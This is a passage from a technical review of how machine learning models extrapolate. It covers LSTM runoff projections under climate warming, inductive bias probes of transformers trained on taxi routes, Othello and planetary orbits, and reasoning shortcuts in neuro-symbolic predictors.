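Planners use rainfall-runoff models to project river flow in a warmer climate. In 2022, Wi and Steinschneider tested an LSTM trained on 15 watersheds in California by raising the temperature and leaving the rain unchanged. The flow should have fallen as evaporation rose, but the LSTM often predicted an increase. A network trained on 531 watersheds across the United States made this mistake less often. Adding the output of a process-based model to the Californian LSTM's inputs also helped in some cases, depending on the process-based model.

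Reichert and colleagues found similar problems with LSTMs trained on large sets of American catchments. They raised either the input precipitation by 10% or the input temperature by 1 °C. To rule out a poor fit as the explanation, they chose catchments where every model reached a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency above 0.8 on the calibration data. The LSTMs generally fitted the measurements better than simple process-based models did, but their responses to the changed inputs sometimes contradicted experts' expectations. The size and even the direction of a response could depend on the training data.

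Experts cannot always state a single expected direction of change. In a warm catchment without snow, warming should reduce the flow, mainly in summer. High in the mountains, it should increase the flow in winter and early spring, because more rain falls in place of snow and the snow melts earlier. It should then reduce the flow later in the year. Reichert and colleagues therefore examined catchments at different altitudes separately. Even when all the models responded in the expected direction, the sizes of their responses sometimes differed, and an expectation about direction cannot determine which model is right.

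*On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) also tests the size of the response, using two formulas for evaporative demand. The Hamon formula uses temperature and day length, while the Priestley–Taylor formula also includes the radiation that supplies energy for evaporation. They give similar values in today's climate, and models fit past flows about equally well with either. After 4 °C of warming, the Hamon estimate is about 16% higher. Earlier research indicates that temperature-based formulas exaggerate the increase. A model that has learned how demand affects evaporation should therefore lose much less water under the Priestley–Taylor estimate.

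The experiment covered 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River. In the three process-based models, the median decline in mean flow was between 17% and 25% with the Hamon estimate of evaporative demand and between 6% and 9% with the Priestley–Taylor estimate. The LSTM's median decline was 20% with the Priestley–Taylor estimate and about the same with the Hamon estimate. It apparently relied on temperature and made little use of the evaporative demand input. The LSTM had predicted past flows far more accurately than the process-based models in watersheds outside the training set.

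Training on more varied watersheds did not remove the problem. The network trained on 531 watersheds predicted a median decline of about 25% for the Great Lakes region. To understand why, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of American watersheds with nearly the same precipitation. When one was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow and about 20% more evaporative demand, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. Warming the air by 4 °C without changing the sunlight raises evaporative demand by only about 11.5%. The network seems to have learned the combined effect of warmth and sunlight as an effect of warmth alone.

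This was the same national network that looked more realistic in the 2022 study. That study mainly checked whether the flow went down, while the later one checked by how much. HydroTuring's warming test would probably miss this fault too, because it sets only a minimum for the response. The LSTM in HydroTuring responded slightly too weakly, while the networks around the Great Lakes responded too strongly. These results are compatible because the networks, inputs and catchments all differ, but they show that LSTMs do not err consistently in one direction.

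Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge the objection that warming the air without changing the sunlight creates an unfamiliar combination of inputs, on which any network may do badly. But climate models project a clear rise in temperature and smaller or less certain changes in the other factors that affect evaporation, so the old relation between temperature and sunlight may not hold in the future either. The objection is stronger for humidity and rainfall, which the experiment held fixed for the Great Lakes models but which would change as the climate warms.

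Besides the daily weather, the networks receive fixed properties of each watershed, including its average temperature. When Wi and Steinschneider updated these as well, the Great Lakes networks predicted implausible increases in flow at 15% to 40% of the sites. The national network, which was trained on more varied data, remained stable, and this is the clearest benefit of that variety in their study.

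They also tested two networks with built-in physics. The first, a mass-conserving LSTM, responded only a little to the choice of formula. Conservation of mass does not determine how much rain should evaporate. They then added the rule that losses from the network cannot exceed evaporative demand. This second version closely followed the process-based models under both formulas, and its predictions of past flows were still competitive with the ordinary LSTM's.

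The second network did well on this test partly by design, because the added rule ties its water losses directly to the formula being tested. Wi and Steinschneider also compared the lost water with satellite-based estimates of evaporation, which they had not used to train any of the models. The network with the extra rule did about as well as the best process-based models, and the network that only conserved mass did worst of all. This is useful support, but it is not fully independent because the satellite product also uses the Priestley–Taylor formula. The rule can also be wrong for a particular watershed, since water may leave through wells or underground flow as well as by evaporation.

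### Larger storms

Unlike warming, extreme floods have sometimes been measured, so researchers can train a model on ordinary years and compare its predictions with a rare flood it has not seen. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (2025) compares hybrid models with LSTMs and process-based models in this way.

In most cases, the hybrid models performed about as well as the LSTM. In the most extreme cases, they had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks.

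*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for a hybrid model, which learns the parameters of a process-based model from data and then calculates hourly flow through the river network. On a standard set of American catchments, its median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.710, slightly below the 0.726 of an LSTM designed for hourly prediction. But for floods expected less than once in a hundred years, its typical error in the height of the peak was about a third lower than the LSTM's 59.4%, and its typical error in timing was 3 hours, compared with 5.5 for the LSTM.

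The comparison does not isolate the effect of the physics. Yang and colleagues developed the hybrid model themselves, and the LSTM used different weather data, so some of the improvement may come from better rainfall estimates.

A comparison within their own family of models avoids this problem. They removed the part that represents rain falling faster than the soil can absorb it, a process that matters mainly in intense storms, along with some of the model's capacity for fast runoff. The median efficiency fell only from 0.710 to 0.706, but the errors at flood peaks increased for floods of every rarity they examined.

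HydroTuring's results also favour hybrid models in extreme rain. Its hybrid entry, an earlier daily model from the same family, passed the extreme-rain test and the warming test, which the LSTM failed. But it did worse than the LSTM when rain replaced snow: its runoff differed by 34.8% of the rain, compared with 8.4% for the LSTM. It also failed the test with hourly data, though by much less than the LSTM. In one control run, it produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain.

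Knowledge-guided models therefore appear to have a limited advantage under unfamiliar conditions. The evidence is most consistent for rare floods, where two comparisons with measured flows and one synthetic test all showed an advantage. For warming, the advantage depends on whether the built-in knowledge covers the relation that warming changes. Around the Great Lakes, limiting evaporation was enough to provide the advantage, but conserving mass alone was not.

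## Testing what a model assumes when it learns a new task

The behavioural tests described so far examine a model on its original training task. But developers often train a network on one broad task, usually predicting the next item in a sequence, so that others can adapt it to new tasks by training it on a little more data. Researchers call such a network a foundation model and the extra training fine-tuning.

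A few examples never determine a whole function, so a fine-tuned network has to extrapolate. Its inductive bias is the kinds of function it tends to learn from limited data. For example, a network that had learned Newton's mechanics from planetary orbits should need only a few examples to learn the force on a planet, because force is a simple function of quantities in that theory. An inductive bias probe tests for such a bias by fitting the network to many small datasets and examining how it extrapolates. The probe's specification of the intended prior knowledge is a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them.

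### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The probe grew out of a test of fixed models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that learns from driving directions also learns the street map. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, wrote each route as a list of turns, such as "north, north, east", and trained transformers to predict the next turn. A transformer is the standard network for language, and at each step it can combine information from all the earlier items in a sequence. The state here is the current intersection and the destination.

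The networks' top-ranked turn was nearly always legal, and a readout probe recovered the current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time. But legal next moves are weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. A model that has no information about the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

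The tests compare longer continuations, and count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its turns a probability above 1%. The sequence compression test uses two routes that lead to the same state, after which the network should accept the same continuations. The sequence distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states, and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

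| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The compression test is strict: a pair of routes fails if the network accepts even one continuation after only one of them. The low scores mattered in practice. When Vafa and colleagues simulated detours by replacing 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network's share was still 97% with half the turns replaced. They found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificial games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did badly. In these experiments, varied training data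 seem to matter more than realistic data.

Later work on the taxi benchmark makes the scores harder to interpret. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks did substantially better. It also excludes test pairs that require planning over longer distances than in training, because a failure to plan could be mistaken for a faulty map. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several turns at once improved compression but slightly reduced the precision of distinction, so improving one score may lower the other.

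### How the probe works

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied the same idea to learning. For states that can be listed, such as the positions of a board game, the inductive bias probe has four steps:

1. Postulate a mapping $\phi$ from inputs to states.
2. Generate 100 small datasets that agree with it. Each one assigns every state an output of 0 or 1 at random and contains 100 inputs with their outputs.
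3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Run all the copies on the same held-out inputs and compare their predictions for pairs of inputs.

The probe does not measure accuracy, because a small dataset leaves some states without an output and several ways of filling them in are equally consistent with the specification. Any function of the state must, however, give the same output to two inputs in the same state. The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, measures how often the copies do this:

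$$\text{R-IB} = P\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right)$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, and the probability covers all the datasets and pairs of inputs. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, measures how often inputs in different states receive different outputs:

$$\text{D-IB} = P\left(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\right)$$

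Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 share a state, inputs 3 and 4 share another, and four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

| Predictions for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Same-state pairs with equal outputs | Different-state pairs with unequal outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The raw R-IB is 7/8 and the raw D-IB is 10/16. Only the copy that predicts 1, 0, 0, 0 breaks the specification, because it gives inputs 1 and 2 different outputs. Predicting 0 everywhere is allowed, but a network that did so for every dataset would have an R-IB of 1 while ignoring the states. We could detect this from its D-IB, which would be 0.

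A perfect learner has a raw D-IB below 1 because two states with random outputs have the same output half the time. In this example, the specification allows four functions (1100, 0011, 1111 and 0000), which together give an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 8/16. Coin-toss predictions also give a D-IB of about 1/2, so only their R-IB of about 1/2 distinguishes them from a perfect learner's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores in their tables so that 1 is perfect and 0 is an uninformative model. In their appendix they describe the scale the other way round, but they also write that larger values mean a stronger bias towards the state, which fits the tables. They do not give the rescaling formula. If an R-IB of 0 corresponds to coin tosses, the 7/8 above would become 0.75. The tables are therefore useful for comparing networks, but a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the pairs passed.

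### Positions on a line and Othello boards

In the simplest experiment, an agent moves along a line with up to five positions. Each input is a list of left moves, right moves and pauses, and the state is the agent's current position. In the Othello experiment, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Vafa and colleagues trained five networks to predict the next move: a transformer, an LSTM, a simpler recurrent network (RNN) and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that, like recurrent networks, carries a memory along the sequence. On both tasks, at least 99% of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal.

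Untrained networks with random initial weights serve as a baseline for how much of each probe score comes from the architecture and the fine-tuning alone. The table gives the rescaled scores before and after training on next moves, for a line with five positions.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
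| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, training raised the R-IB of every network, but none came close to 1, even though a running count gives the position exactly. The scores were high with two positions and fell as Vafa and colleagues added more. On Othello, training lowered the D-IB of every network, so the trained networks treated different boards alike more often than the untrained ones.

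Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since that is all a network needs to know to predict a legal move. To test this, they compared pairs of different states that had the same legal moves with pairs that did not. For the transformer on Othello, D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. D-IB was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in all five networks on both tasks. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from the moves, many of the wrong boards it produced had the same legal moves as the true one. This is good evidence that the networks rely partly on a coarser state than the board. But boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, so legal moves may not explain the whole gap.

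It is less clear that the scores predict how well a network will learn a useful task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three questions about the board, such as which colour has more tiles. They summarised the probe by the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), reported correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, and concluded that networks with better scores transfer better. But they reported the correlations without their signs, and the correlations calculated from their tables are negative, meaning that a higher ratio went with lower accuracy across the ten trained and untrained networks.

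Much of this comes from the untrained RNN. Its predictions differ between almost any two inputs, so its D-IB is 0.99 and its ratio is about 23, although it was among the least accurate networks. Training the transformer on Othello games reduced its ratio from about 4.5 to 1.9, but its accuracy at judging which colour has more tiles rose from 75% to 96%. The ratio is therefore a poor summary, and the Othello results do not support using it to choose a network for a new task.

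The choice of datasets may explain part of the conflict. Because the probe assigns outputs to boards at random, two boards that differ by one tile are as likely to have different outputs as two that have little in common. A network that gives similar boards similar outputs would do well at comparing the numbers of tiles but could have a low D-IB. The scores also depend on the size of the datasets. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36, while with 500 examples the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. Its R-IB was the highest of the five networks with 10 examples and the third highest with 500. Varying the number of fine-tuning steps from 50 to 500 had much less effect.

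### Planetary orbits

In the paper's best-known experiment, which concerns gravity, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million planetary systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. This score has the same form as the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, and a high value is easy to get here because a planet moves little between observations. Repeating the last position would give about 0.998. The model's forecasts 100 steps ahead are more impressive, with about a thousandth of the squared error that repeating the last position would give.

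The postulated state consists of the masses of the star and the planet, their relative position and their relative velocity. In a plane, this makes six numbers. Since such states rarely coincide exactly, the probe has to measure degrees of similarity. Vafa and colleagues generated 100 datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state, fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each, and compared the predictions for every pair of inputs:

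$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\left(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\right)^2$$

This quantity is close to zero if the copies consistently make similar predictions for the two inputs. The researchers also calculated it for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the sequence of positions. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, its values would match the oracle's, but they were far off. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

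They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. The predicted forces were poor in both size and direction. To find out what law they followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches through formulas built from a list of permitted operations for one that is short and fits the data well. They fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in about 9,000 other systems and applied the search to five samples of its predictions:

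| Source of the predictions | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ (the true law) |
| Transformer, sample 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Transformer, sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Transformer, sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Transformer, sample 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Transformer, sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

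Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance, and each formula holds up to a constant factor. None of the transformer's formulas contains both masses, and three do not contain the distance. The oracle's result shows that the search can find the right law from predictions that follow it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their experiment does not establish this. The five samples are random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and when no short formula fits well, a small change in the data can change which one it returns. The table is still strong evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law.

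The comparison with the oracle also needs care, because the oracle receives the masses while the transformer receives only positions. A planet ten times as heavy would follow nearly the same orbit, and the simulation leaves out the pull between planets, so a network can infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from the positions. Without that mass, no network can calculate the absolute size of the force.

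Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in several ways. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses, but the predictions were still poor. For the symbolic regression, they gave the transformer the true force at two points in every test orbit, which is enough to work out the product of the masses. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move visibly around their common centre and the masses can be inferred from the motion. The probe results were nearly the same, and symbolic regression produced a force proportional to $m_1 e^{-r}$, so missing information does not explain the failure.

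In a smaller test, three large language models from 2025 received the positions in a planetary system and ten true force values, with no explanation of what the values were. Most predictions were poor. The test used only five systems and no fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence even about those three models.

### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure comes from the way the transformer received and processed the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of trainable numbers, which start out random. Neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released transformer and found that it had only partly learned this. The best linear readout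 of a coordinate from these numbers had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on the distances between bodies, which the network can hardly calculate from such rough positions.

They then trained networks on simulated orbits with continuous coordinates. Small forecasting errors build up quickly in such networks, so they added noise to the positions during training to teach the networks to correct these errors. The networks forecast more accurately than those trained on binned coordinates, but when given 100 past positions, they still did not represent the force precisely. Readout probes recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force.

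The result reversed when Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the last two positions. Newton's law relates force to acceleration, so two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one over a short time step, but they provide little information for fitting an ellipse. Readout probes now recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. This network was also worse at long forecasts, because it could not average out noise by fitting a curve to many points.

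These findings weaken the claim that a transformer trained on orbits finds no coherent structure. An ellipse correctly describes a planet's path around a single star. For a known star, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's position and velocity, so a network that represents ellipses may hold much of the same information in another form. But simple functions of position and velocity can be complicated functions of the ellipse's parameters, so such a network could do badly on a probe that uses linear functions of Newton's state. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test a specification that someone has proposed. A low score therefore means that the network does not extrapolate from the specified state, though it may extrapolate from another one that works equally well for the original task.

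Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks, so they have not shown that a network limited to two positions would learn new tasks in a Newtonian way. Their orbits were also simpler because they all had the same fixed star, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. In addition, the network may not use a quantity to make its predictions even if a readout probe can recover it.

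Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) come closer to a replication in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits, fine-tuned them with 25 true forces per orbit, and compared the predicted force directions with the true ones on eight planets at two time steps. Their score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at a right angle. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.337, which is remarkably low because the force points from the planet to the star and the network is given both positions.

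A version that used positions relative to the star, and was also trained to have activations that changed predictably over time, averaged 0.544. It beat the ordinary transformer in 13 of the 16 cases and kept an advantage when the star's mass doubled. So how a network represents positions does affect how it learns about forces, as Liu and colleagues argue, but these changes fell well short of solving the problem. The comparison rests on a single training run of each network.

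### A network with the laws of motion built in

Three years before the transformer experiment, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered the law of gravitation from a neural network. Their paper, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in total. It extended a method introduced in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), in which a network calculates an interaction for each pair of objects.

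Lemos and colleagues' network computes one vector for every pair of bodies from the displacement between them. It applies this vector to one body and its opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides the sum by a trainable number for that body. Since acceleration equals force divided by mass under Newton's second law, the vector acts as a force and the trainable number as a mass. They trained the network to match the observed accelerations without giving it the mass of any planet or moon.

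After training, they applied symbolic regression only to the part that computes the vector for a pair. The search tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

which is Newton's law of gravitation. The trainable numbers differed from the true masses by about 9% on average. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula in place of the learned part and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network from which they had extracted it.

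The errors in the masses were largest for bodies that barely affect any other, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Lemos and colleagues call such masses unidentifiable, because changing them hardly changes the data. The same difficulty separates the oracle from the transformer in the experiment of Vafa and colleagues, and building in the laws of motion does not remove it.

The two results are compatible because the networks had very different tasks. The transformer had to find a useful state in a long list of positions. The network of Lemos and colleagues already treated acceleration as the sum of pairwise forces divided by mass, so it only had to learn how the force depends on the masses and the displacement. It was also trained on accelerations, which are much closer to forces than future positions are. Lemos and colleagues stress that they could recover the law only because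 of such assumptions, but measuring how much each one contributed would require training the network without it.

Symbolic regression was also easier for Lemos and colleagues because they allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and supplied the distance as an input. Vafa and colleagues allowed sines, cosines and exponentials, which can produce elaborate formulas from noisy predictions. More importantly, Lemos and colleagues searched for a law in a component designed to compute the force. A formula that closely fits this component describes a step in the network's own calculation, whereas one fitted to a transformer's final outputs describes only how its predictions relate to its inputs, and the network may compute those predictions in some other way.

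## Rules obeyed with the wrong concepts

The force component in the network of Lemos and colleagues learned the meaning its designers intended, but a component can also learn a different one. Neuro-symbolic predictors show this problem most clearly. In these models, a neural network maps an input, such as an image, to named concepts, and a rule layer infers a label from those concepts. Their typical content mismatch is the reasoning shortcut, in which the model infers correct labels from wrong concepts, so the error is hidden.

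### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with a simplified driving task. The network receives an image from a dashboard camera and returns one probability that it contains a pedestrian and another that it contains a red light. According to the rule, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. The rule layer adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to a label:

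$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c)=y} p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ is a combination of concept values, and $\beta(c)$ is the label the rule assigns to $c$. For example, if the network assigns independent probabilities of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, the probability of "stop" is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.92$. Training adjusts the network to make the correct labels more probable. The training data usually contain only the labels, because marking every concept in every image is expensive.

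Swapping the two probabilities in this example would also give 0.92. A network that systematically mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa therefore has the same training loss as a correct one. This confusion is a reasoning shortcut, and more images would not help correct it, even if they covered every combination of pedestrians and lights.

Now suppose that engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian.

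| Scene | Network's concepts | Action under the ordinary rule | Action in an emergency | Correct action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Formal verification might not catch this. A solver could prove that the ambulance always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but the network determines when that concept is active. The model's explanations would also be wrong, since they would attribute a stop for a pedestrian to a red light. But the shortcut does no harm if the user only needs correct labels under the original rule and in familiar conditions.

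Changing the type of rule layer does not solve the problem. DeepProbLog computes the sum above exactly. The semantic loss uses the same kind of probability as a penalty during training and drops the rules afterwards. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. When the network is certain of its concepts, all three treat the same labels as consistent with the rules, so they have the same shortcuts in which the network is certain of the wrong concepts.

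### Counting the possible meanings

A small example shows how the training data determine the number of shortcuts. A network classifies images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3, one image at a time, and the rule layer adds two of its answers. The training data contain pairs of images with their sums, but no labels for single digits. We can count the ways of assigning an answer to each digit that make every training sum correct.

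| Sums in the training data | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| 0+3 and 1+2 | 16 |
| 0+3, 1+2 and 0+1 | 2 |
| 0+3, 1+2, 0+1 and 0+0 | 1 |

With the first two sums, the answers for 0 and 3 only have to add up to 3, so they can be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The same is true of the answers for 1 and 2, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 mappings. The sum 0+1 requires the answers for 0 and 1 to be 0 and 1 in some order, and each order determines the other two answers. One order gives the intended mapping, and the other swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. This wrong mapping fits all three sums but gives 0 for 1+1. Adding 0+0 to the training data rules it out, because the network would answer 2 instead of 0.

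Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this kind of count into a general theorem. Let $g$ be the true concept values in an input and $\alpha(g)$ the values that the network returns. The number of mappings that fit the labels perfectly is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\left\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\right\}$$

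where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of mappings that the network can learn, and the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of these mappings is the intended one and the rest are shortcuts.

The theorem assumes that each image determines its true concepts, so there are no ambiguous digits, and that the concepts determine a single label. It also assumes correct rules and unlimited data for the concept combinations that occur in training. Shortcuts can exist even under these conditions.

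The count depends on four things:

- The knowledge matters because a rule that gives many concept combinations the same label cannot tell them apart.
- The data matter because each new combination adds a condition, as the sums did above.
- The loss matters because an extra term can penalise mappings that fit the labels.
- The family of networks matters because it determines which mappings are in $\mathcal{A}$.

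The number of shortcuts can depend heavily on the family of networks. Suppose that the digit network receives both images at once and can give any pair of answers to any pair of digits. Even after training on all 16 ordered pairs of digits, the network can map each pair to any pair with the same sum. Four pairs have the sum 3, for example, which allows $4^4 = 256$ mappings for that sum alone. Multiplying over all the sums gives 2,985,984 mappings, only one of which is correct. If the network must process each image separately and in the same way, only the correct mapping remains.

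Processing each digit separately is not always enough to ensure that a network learns the intended concepts. If the label only indicates whether two binary digits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still predict every label correctly, because swapping both values doesn't change whether they differ.

The formula only counts mappings in which the network puts all its probability on one answer. A network could also spread probability over several concepts. For predictors based on probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues prove under the same assumptions that every perfect solution is a mixture of the mappings in the count. If only the intended mapping remains, every perfect solution uses the right concepts for the combinations in the training data, though the network may still fail on new combinations.

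The results above cover networks that fit the labels perfectly. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth obtained a result for imperfect networks, which the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues includes. It applies when a network processes each of $k$ objects separately and the rules give different labels to $k$ copies of one concept and $k$ copies of another. Addition is such a rule, since 0+0, 1+1 and 2+2 all have different sums. As the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most proportional to the $k$-th root of the label error. With two digits, reducing this bound tenfold therefore requires reducing the label error a hundredfold. Even when there are no exact shortcuts, a small label error is weaker evidence about the concepts than it appears.

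### Looking for shortcuts before training

Counting the valid mappings requires only the rules, the concept combinations in the data and the permitted mappings, so an investigator can look for shortcuts before training a network. Listing mappings by hand soon becomes impossible, since there are ten billion ways to map ten digits to ten answers. The tool countrss translates the conditions into a logical formula whose solutions are the valid mappings, then estimates how many there are.

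*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proposes an algorithm that searches for the mappings themselves. It first checks that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, then excludes it and uses a solver to look for another. If the solver proves that there is no other, the task has no shortcuts among the mappings the search covers. Any other mapping it finds is a shortcut that an engineer can inspect, and one is enough to show that the task is unsafe.

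Like checking monotonicity, ruling out shortcuts is co-NP-complete. A shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out shortcuts in every task. Checking whether any two concepts can be swapped is not sufficient. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, three outputs must each be one higher than the one before, with 0 counted as the number after 2. The intended answers are 0, 1 and 2. Swapping any two of them breaks the rule, but shifting all three to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 does not.

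They applied the algorithm to eight benchmark tasks. Four involve handwritten digits, two involve logical patterns in images of objects (Kandinsky and CLE4EVR), and two involve driving (BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA). They repeated the count for one-to-one mappings, in which no two outputs share a concept.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
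| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

Each search took at most about half a second, but it stopped after finding 10,000 solutions. The results for the digit tasks are informative because the constraints fully describe those tasks. For the other four, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples per task, and they simplified Kandinsky. A real training set would add constraints that could rule out many of these mappings, so the large counts can't be used to infer how many shortcuts the full tasks have.

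The one-to-one column shows what would happen if the network had to use every concept once, but ordinary training on sums does not require this.

### Checking a trained network

A network can train on a task with shortcuts without learning one. The most direct way to check is to label the concepts in some test images and measure the network's accuracy on them. An investigator who already has a list of possible mappings needs only a few labels. In the example with three sums, the one remaining wrong mapping changes every digit, so a few labelled images of any one digit would expose it.

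*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) measured concept accuracy on MNIST-Half, whose training data contain only the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The first two sums determine the answers for 0 and 1, but two wrong mappings of 2, 3 and 4 also give the correct sums. One maps them to 3, 2 and 3, and the other maps them to 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0+2 excludes both, because 0 must map to 0 and so 2 must map to 2.

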